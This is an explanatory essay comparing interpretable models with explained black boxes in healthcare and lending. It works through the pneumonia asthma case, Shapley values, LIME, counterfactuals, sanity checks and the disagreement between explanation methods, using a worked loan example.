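*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s that shows what a readable model can reveal. The study aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

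Another system in the study, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that care.

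The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to correct the network for asthma, but not what else it might have learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project, and on a much larger set of patients at risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

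| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models matched or beat the black boxes. They had also learned the asthma pattern, and their graphs showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed these two earlier because the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about them, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A model can be easy to read but too simple to show what is wrong with the data.

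Testing would not have caught the problem either. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated asthma as protective. Caruana (2022) observes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under normal care. It becomes dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care.

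### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that people must trade accuracy for interpretability, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. Her best-known evidence is a list of three rules for predicting reoffending, produced by the CORELS algorithm. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. This counts against COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison does not show how well a modern black box would do. Rudin's credit example is a fairer test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which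 was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

Older comparisons support the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy, even on fixed datasets.

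That conclusion no longer holds for the best black boxes. TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks methods on 51 tables of data. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced it, LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, ranked above TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These two are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. Such a model reads a lender's past cases as context and predicts new ones without further training. By November 2026 foundation models held the top ten places out of 99 in the table that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published:

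| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average shortfall from the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, reflects how often one method beats another. By the usual formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of tables, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The last column shows the percentage by which the lowest error on each table is below the method's own error. The EBM is only slightly worse than LightGBM and far better than a linear model. Kumo-Tabular's error is very roughly a sixth lower than the EBM's. For a credit model with an AUC of 0.80, cutting the error by a sixth would raise the AUC to about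 0.83.

Black-box models can be more accurate than interpretable ones even on small datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. But in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), foundation models also lead on the 36 smallest TabArena datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training cases.

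A lender still cannot infer from an average over 51 tables how much accuracy it would lose on its own data. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares methods on six datasets. In predicting the number of bicycles hired each hour, the more complex models had much lower errors: the typical error was 142 for a linear model, 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for one with pairs. The gain was small on 70,692 health records used to predict diabetes, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and the EBM with pairs 0.831.

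Rudin also replies that contests on fixed datasets leave out most of the work. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains. This is a good reason to build a readable model early, but it does not show that the readable model should make the final predictions, because a black box trained on the corrected data would benefit too.

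### Images, text and language models

A points score needs features that already mean something, but a single pixel in a scan of millions means too little to be assigned points. A linear model can sometimes compete with a black box if experts first turn the raw data into elaborate features, but Lipton notes that this makes the features hard to interpret.

For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that classifies by comparison. To identify a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. A person can follow the final sum, but the layers that determine what counts as similar are still a black box.

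For language models there is no readable substitute. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose a readable model, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. In a decision about benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's documents, and the network would then work out the result. Experts would set up the network in advance, and claimants could challenge any part of it. Reliably turning ambiguous text into fixed variables remains an open problem.

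A lender could use the same division with its points score. A language model might misread a bank statement and record a late payment that never happened, but the error would appear in a named field where the applicant could see it.

### Many models fit the same data

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Data on people are limited and noisy, so many different models predict almost equally well. Researchers call all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one's the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

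This lets developers add requirements without expecting to lose much accuracy. A lender might insist that risk never falls as late payments rise, or that the score has no more than five lines, and look for a model in the set that complies. Such a model is likely but not guaranteed to exist, and its chances depend on how accurate the best model is. When better black boxes lower the best achievable error, models that used to be close to the best may drop out of the set. Tabular foundation models may have pushed simple models out of the set in this way on some tables.

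Because different models can fit the same data about equally well, it is risky to read any one of them as a description of the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several additive models on the COMPAS data. One showed almost no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong effect, although they were about equally accurate. Each model's graph correctly showed what that model had learned, but an auditor who saw only the first would have found no sign of racial bias.

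The model without the race effect was sparse, meaning its training favoured a few strong features. Such a model can pick up the influence of race through features correlated with it. Sparse models may also perform worse for small groups. On census income data, the sparse model's loss was 5% higher than the fuller model's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

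### When a readable form is not readable

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable in themselves. A long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a small neural network. Rudin's position is compatible with this, since she recommends sparse models and cites the estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The pneumonia model with pairwise interactions had 56 terms, each with its own graph. A doctor could check the terms that matter for one patient but could hardly keep the whole model in mind.

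The individual graphs can also be a problem. Koike argues that an EBM's curves and heat maps are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. His alternative allows only smooth, single-peaked shapes. With three such shapes, it predicts who survived the Titanic, and one of them shows that women in first class were more likely to survive. With 15 shapes, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs. On the bicycle data, its error of 66 fell between those of the two EBMs, so it was less accurate than the better one.

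An interpretable model may also rely on features that do not measure what their names suggest. In a model of intensive-care patients, Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death dropped sharply at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Staff seldom took this measurement for healthier patients, and the people who prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The model was therefore treating 332 as a sign that staff had not thought the test necessary. The jagged risk curve was useful here because a smooth one would have hidden the artefact.

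Even the direction of an effect can depend on which other variables the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

### Conditions that favour each choice

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one, and accepting more complexity only if it brings a relevant gain in performance. In late 2026 a lender should also run a tabular foundation model on the same data to see how much less accurate the interpretable models are. It should compare the models' decisions at its own threshold, for example by counting the good borrowers each model refuses, because a higher AUC may change very few decisions.

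Rudin suggests two rules that would make such comparisons routine. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She argues that neither would happen without pressure, because companies can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for an interpretable one only three lines long. The weaker rule seems more useful now that the two kinds of model often differ in accuracy, since it would show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model without settling whether that loss is acceptable.

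| | Favours a readable model | Favours an explained black box |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A table of features with plain meanings | Images, sound or free text |
| Accuracy on the organisation's own data | The gap changes few decisions | The gap changes many decisions, with serious consequences |
| Training data | Past treatment or missing records may have distorted outcomes | Independent checks show that the outcomes are reliable |
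| Outside information | Decision-makers often know things the model does not | The input contains nearly everything relevant |
| Challenges | People need to check and dispute each entry | A retest or second opinion can settle a dispute |

The loan example matches the left-hand column on every row except perhaps accuracy, which the lender can measure only for the applicants it accepted. A hospital that reads scans mostly matches the right-hand column, though a post-hoc explanation may still help it catch gross errors. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. She concedes that an explained model would have exposed this as well as an interpretable one.

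## Producing an explanation for a black-box prediction

Most post-hoc methods work without looking inside the black box. They change something about a case, run the model again and compare the predictions.

Suppose the lender has replaced its points score with a black box. The applicant has high debt (more than 40% of her income) and a late payment. With everything else about her unchanged, the model gives these risks of default:

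| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 40% of income | 10% | 15% |
| High debt | 25% | 45% |

The applicant's risk is 45%, which is above the lender's 20% limit, so the lender refuses her. From a starting risk of 10%, high debt alone adds 15 percentage points and a late payment alone adds 5, but the two together add 35. The extra 15 points appear only when an applicant has both problems, and explanation methods differ in how they divide those points.

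### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the black box near one case with a simple formula. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered versions of the case, for example by changing some features or deleting some words from a text.
2. Run the black box on each version and record the prediction.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
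4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the predictions, so that close versions count most. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

If only the two problems can change, there are four versions of the applicant. Suppose each problem removed cuts a version's weight to a quarter. The best-fitting linear model then adds 27 points for high debt and 17 for the late payment. If all four versions count equally, it adds 22.5 and 12.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the figures approach 30 and 20, the number of points her risk would fall if she removed only that problem.

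On real data, the width can change the explanation completely. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explains one prediction from a wine dataset at three widths. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the features' order of importance. At 0.1, every feature got an importance of zero because almost all the weight fell on the original case, leaving almost nothing to compare it with.

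In an artificial example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), narrow and wide neighbourhoods gave similar results far from the boundary between two classes, but significantly different results close to it. A borderline applicant may therefore get a less stable explanation than one the model rates as clearly safe. Researchers still disagree about how to set the neighbourhood's width, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the linear model fits the black box's predictions, which would at least warn them of a poor approximation.

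### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among its features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The same rule can divide a company's profit among its employees. Each employee's share is the amount their arrival adds to the profit, averaged over every order in which the employees could arrive.

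For the applicant, the features "arrive" in one of two orders:

| Order | Added by high debt | Added by late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 15 (from 10% to 25%) | 20 (from 25% to 45%) |
| Late payment first | 30 (from 15% to 45%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average | 22.5 | 12.5 |

The two averages are the Shapley shares, and they sum to the 35-point rise. Each includes half of the 15 points that arise only from the combination. For a model with d features, the share of feature i is

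φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up an amount for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The amounts plus the starting value must equal the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's amount must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME can break the first condition. With all four versions weighted equally, its linear model puts the applicant's risk at 41.25% instead of the predicted 45%.

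A model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets of features, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of those sets. KernelSHAP does this by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but uses weights that produce Shapley values.

### The comparison behind a Shapley share

A black box needs a value for every feature, so a program cannot leave out the applicant's debt. It must substitute someone else's debt or a fixed value, known as a baseline. The shares above compare her with an applicant who has neither problem.

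Suppose the lender instead compares her with a group in which 60% have high debt but no late payment and 40% have neither problem. The group's average risk is 19%, which leaves 26 points to explain. The explanation now attributes 9 points to her debt and 17 to the late payment, because her debt no longer sets her apart from most of the group. Both explanations are correct, but they use different comparisons. For this reason, *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution.

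The program often draws the comparison group from past cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a new draw can produce a different explanation for the same person and model.

A baseline of zero for every feature can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which swapping the codes 0 and 1 for gender changes the amount attributed to a man's gender from 0 to −10, although the model's prediction for him stays the same.

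Correlated features require another choice. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants have many credit cards. The model does not use this feature, but everyone with high debt has many cards and nobody else does. A marginal Shapley value fills in missing features from the whole comparison group, whatever the applicant's other features are, so the cards get a share of zero. A conditional Shapley value fills them in from people who match the applicant on the features already included, so including her cards also reveals her debt. If high debt and late payments are both rare among other applicants, the conditional shares are about 10 points for debt, 10 for the cards and 15 for the late payment. The late payment now ranks first because the contribution of debt is split between debt and the cards, which the model does not use.

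The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a model of death risk that did not use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values assigned that feature high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that a diabetes model did not use seven of its ten features and that the conditional method still assigned importance to them. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that such a model uses a forbidden feature.

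Conditional values can still help an auditor who wants to know whether permitted features are standing in for a forbidden one. Marginal values are better for finding out which features the model itself uses, but they rely on predictions for unrealistic people, such as someone with a low weight and a high body mass index.

Even marginal values can give credit to features that play no part in the prediction being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves this for models that use different formulas for different groups. For example, a lender's model might consider business turnover only for self-employed applicants. An employee's explanation could still give turnover some credit, because the calculation includes versions of her with someone else's employment status.

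The shares also depend on which output the program explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the direction of its effect, can differ between the probability and the accept-or-reject decision. If the lender explains the decision, counting refusal as 1 and acceptance as 0, high debt gets the whole share, because adding it turns acceptance into refusal whether it is added before or after the late payment, and adding the late payment never does.

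*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of calculating Shapley values with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with predictions from a logistic regression or boosted trees. Reviewers found explanations with a zero baseline less clear than average. Several of the other versions increased reviewers' confidence, but none improved their accuracy.

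### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000.

Without the high debt, the applicant's risk would have been 15% and she would have got her loan. Removing only the late payment would have left her risk at 25%, still above the limit. Yet the late payment has a Shapley share of 12.5 points, more than a third of the rise in her risk.

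The Shapley shares divide up the rise in her risk, while the counterfactual identifies a change that would reverse the decision. If the lender's limit were 30%, removing either problem would be enough, but at 12% she would have to remove both. Her Shapley shares would be the same at all three limits, because the limit isn't used to calculate them.

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how often changing highly ranked features reverses a prediction. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest reversed the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing features outside the top three worked almost every time, though this comparison favours the lower-ranked features because up to 17 of them could change together.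 The results still show that an applicant should not treat a list of important features as a list of things to fix.

With many features, a computer has to search for a counterfactual. The method from Wachter and colleagues looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the prediction for the altered case, y′ is the desired prediction, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The program starts from random values, adjusts them to reduce the total, and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes, instead finds any change that reverses the prediction and then refines it.

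The distance measure determines which counterfactual the search returns. Suppose the black box uses income only to judge whether debt is high, and the applicant could change the decision by either paying off €3,000 of her debt or earning €7,500 more. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If debts typically vary by €5,000 and incomes by €15,000, the distances are 0.6 for the repayment and 0.5 for the pay rise. The search would return the pay rise, even if it were much harder for her to achieve.

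A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues used a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. With plain squared distances, one student's counterfactual included an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distances, the counterfactuals kept earlier grades the same and mostly changed test scores. They also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

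*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) lists closeness to the original case and a small number of changed features as the usual criteria for counterfactuals. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that also rewards differences between counterfactuals, so the applicant could see both the repayment and the pay rise and choose between them. Someone should still check whether each suggestion is realistic, because a basic search changes features independently. For example, a better-paid job could reset her time in the job to zero and raise her risk again.

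### Heatmaps for images

LIME can produce a heatmap of the influential parts of an image by dividing it into patches, greying out different combinations and fitting a linear model to the black box's predictions for the altered images. The explanation can only describe the effect of patches being present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

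Other methods work from inside the neural network. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and gradually turns it into the real image. At each stage a computer calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score. For pixel i, with value xᵢ in the real image x and x′ᵢ in the baseline x′, the credit is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so Sundararajan and Najmi note that it does not work for decision trees.

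The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that is black in both images has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 in the formula and gets no credit, however much it affected the network's output. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a heatmap made with a black baseline could miss air in the wrong place, which can be a sign of disease.

### Similar cases and named concepts

A loan officer may find it easier to judge a prediction from comparable borrowers than from a list of shares. A program could show three past borrowers with similar debts and a late payment, along with the risk the model predicted for each and whether they repaid. As with counterfactuals, the distance measure determines which borrowers count as similar.

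The similar cases can be invented. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) describes a healthcare prototype that uses DiCE to generate patient records close to the original, both as counterfactuals, where the prediction must differ, and as similar cases, where it must stay the same. Invented patients can show a doctor how the model behaves, but not whether it tends to be right about such patients, because they have no outcomes.

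Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have names for. One method, TCAV, starts with images that people have chosen to illustrate a concept, such as fluid around the lungs. It compares the network's internal values for these images with those for random images and finds the direction in which they differ. It then reports the share of images in a class, such as pneumonia, whose score for that class would rise if their internal values moved slightly in that direction. This tests the model across a class of images, but only for concepts that someone thought to include. A hospital that tested only for fluid would not discover that its network was responding to the word "portable" on the scan.

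### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the output of another method into prose. Given the applicant's Shapley shares, it might write that high debt accounts for about two thirds of the rise in her risk and the late payment for the rest. Anyone with the shares can check this sentence. If the model added that high repayments leave her little money for emergencies, that reason would not come from the shares, which show how much debt raises her risk but not why.

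Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe a system called Explingo that includes such a check. One language model writes the account of the SHAP output, and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) uses a language model to turn a set of DiCE counterfactuals into text for the person concerned. Any weakness in the original output carries over into the text. If the lender chose an odd comparison group, even a well-written account of the shares would still be based on that group.

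When a language model gives reasons for its own prediction, readers have no separate output to check them against. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course and explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles for 55 of 58 students. How convincing the reasons sounded therefore depended largely on the instruction and is a poor guide to how sure anyone should be of the prediction.

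### Matching the method to the reader

| Method | Question it can answer | Readers it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features move predictions for cases close to this one? | Developers looking for faults |
| SHAP | How does each feature contribute to the difference from a comparison group? | Developers, auditors and trained decision-makers |
| Counterfactual | What change would reverse the decision? | Affected people seeking recourse; auditors checking for discrimination |
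| Heatmap | Which parts of the image affected the score? | Developers looking for irrelevant cues |
| Similar cases | How does the model treat comparable people? | Decision-makers who know the field |
| Named concepts | Does the model respond to this idea? | Auditors working with experts in the field |

A written account suits readers who would struggle with a chart or a set of numbers, but the underlying explanation method determines which question it answers.

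Developers can use an explanation without knowing anything about the person in the case. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation let developers see that the model had learned a quirk of the data, which they could not tell from its accuracy score.

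Explanations that cover many cases are less useful if they depend heavily on the method used to produce them. Mothilal and Tan compared explanations of a model that used more than 200 features to predict hospital admission. DiCE put the most weight on information from triage, LIME on the patient's main complaint, and SHAP on demographic features. An auditor might investigate discrimination after seeing only the SHAP results, but find nothing to worry about after seeing only the LIME results.

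If the refused applicant's record is correct, the most practical explanation for her is a counterfactual about her debt. If the late payment is an error, the smallest counterfactual would not mention it, because correcting it alone would not get her the loan. The lender could support both recourse and contestation by giving her the counterfactual and the recorded facts that raised her risk.

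## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Suppose a lender's black-box model raised its estimate of an applicant's risk mainly because of her postcode. An explanation based on her debts would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would identify her postcode as the main reason, though a loan officer might take it for a mistake.

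Reading explanations and keeping the ones that seem sensible does not test whether they are faithful to the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which people found language models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was had no correlation with how well it helped people predict the model's other answers.

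It is hard to compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasons because, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, nobody usually knows those reasons for a real black box. A developer can test an explanation method on a model simple enough to read, such as a points score, and see whether it recovers the points. The method may still fail on a model made of several hundred decision trees, so most checks look for signs of failure instead.

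### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test randomised the weights of trained image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. The second trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The new network memorised over 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images.

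Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score, while GradCAM makes a coarser map from the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change no matter how much of the network was randomised.

In the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative credit broke down almost at once. The method multiplies each pixel's credit by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the original picture stays visible in the heatmap whatever the network does. Some heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

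A method that passes a sanity check depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe the model wrongly. A method may also fail because of the test images rather than a flaw in the method. When an image contains a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

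Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and found that the maps changed a great deal. The paper took this as a sign that the maps show what the model responds to in an image, but the test can't support a conclusion that strong.

A lender could run the second test on its credit model by shuffling the records of who repaid, retraining the model, and explaining its decisions about the same applicants again. If the explanations hardly changed, they would not depend on what the model had learned about repayment.

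### Deleting the features said to matter

If debt mattered most to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction more than removing any other factor. The refused applicant's Shapley shares pass this check because her debt has a larger share than her late payment, and removing the debt lowers her predicted risk more than removing the late payment does.

Deletion is harder with images. Greying out part of a scan produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the network's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Krishna and colleagues describe a test called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the features the explanation ranked highest. A large loss of accuracy suggests those features mattered.

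Retraining creates another problem, because the result concerns a new model. If applicants with high debt also tend to have many credit cards, a model retrained without debt would use the number of cards instead and predict just as well. The test would then wrongly suggest that debt had not mattered to the original model. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need explanations often have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it.

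Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which explanation method is most faithful.

### Repeating the method

LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so a second run on the same applicant can give a different explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP.

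Patel also replaced exact ages in the data with age bands. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the bands and other conditions. For 45% to 94% of cases, the SHAP attributions changed a lot even though the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed, which suggests a lender can rely on the ranking more than on each feature's exact share.

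LIME appeared less affected by the recoding. However, in four of the six conditions, its attribution for age changed no more than it ordinarily varied between runs, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

Leonelli considers unstable explanations worse than none, because nearly identical people can get very different reasons for the same prediction. Some of that instability may accurately reflect the model. If a model treats debt above 40% of income as high, two applicants on either side of that threshold should get different explanations, and giving them the same one would be stable but wrong. This does not justify an explanation that changes between two runs on the same applicant.

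### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most of them minded when the top features, their order or their direction differed, but not when only the numbers did, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

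The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and named the result the disagreement problem. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. For the 11 most important words in news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten in the same position.

The highest and lowest rank correlations between explanation methods, where 1 means identical rankings, were both for photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both divided the picture into patches, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

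Credit models show the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall but ordered them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A lender that told the public what its model mainly considers would give a different answer depending on which method it used.

People who work with these methods have no agreed way to choose between them. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, participants described using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

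Sarpong and Commey argue that there is often no answer to which explanation is correct, because the methods rest on different choices. They can differ on what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the case with, which path leads from the baseline to the case, which altered cases count as close, and what quantity to pass back through a neural network. For example, the refused applicant's debt gets 22.5 points under one comparison and 9 under another. An auditor who knows which comparison produced each figure can use both.

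Disagreement is more worrying when the methods were set up with the same choices, because it then suggests sampling noise or a fault in the program. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true to the model, since two methods can share a flaw. Developers can also train a model to make the methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does by making the amount of disagreement adjustable. People can manipulate explanations too, so an independent tester's results deserve more weight than a supplier's.

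### What the impossibility results prove

If an explanation attributes a large share of an applicant's predicted risk to her income, she will probably assume that earning more would lower the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she cannot infer this from the share alone.

SHAP can give the same explanation for two models that respond differently to a change in income. Suppose two lenders use models that estimate risk from income alone. Both models put the risk at 45% for an applicant earning €30,000 and at 10% for someone earning €60,000, and both use that 10% as the baseline. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference, so income gets 35 points in both models. In the first model, the risk falls steadily as income rises, and a €5,000 raise would cut the applicant's risk to about 39%. In the second, the same raise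 would increase it to 50%, and the risk would fall only at higher incomes.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the case, there are two models, one responding each way, for which such a method gives the feature the same share. No rule for reading the shares can therefore guarantee better results than random guessing.

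The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature must be able to take many values near the case, and the baseline must include values further away. Income meets this condition, but a yes-or-no entry for late payments does not.
- The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe those correctly.

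The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, then used explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

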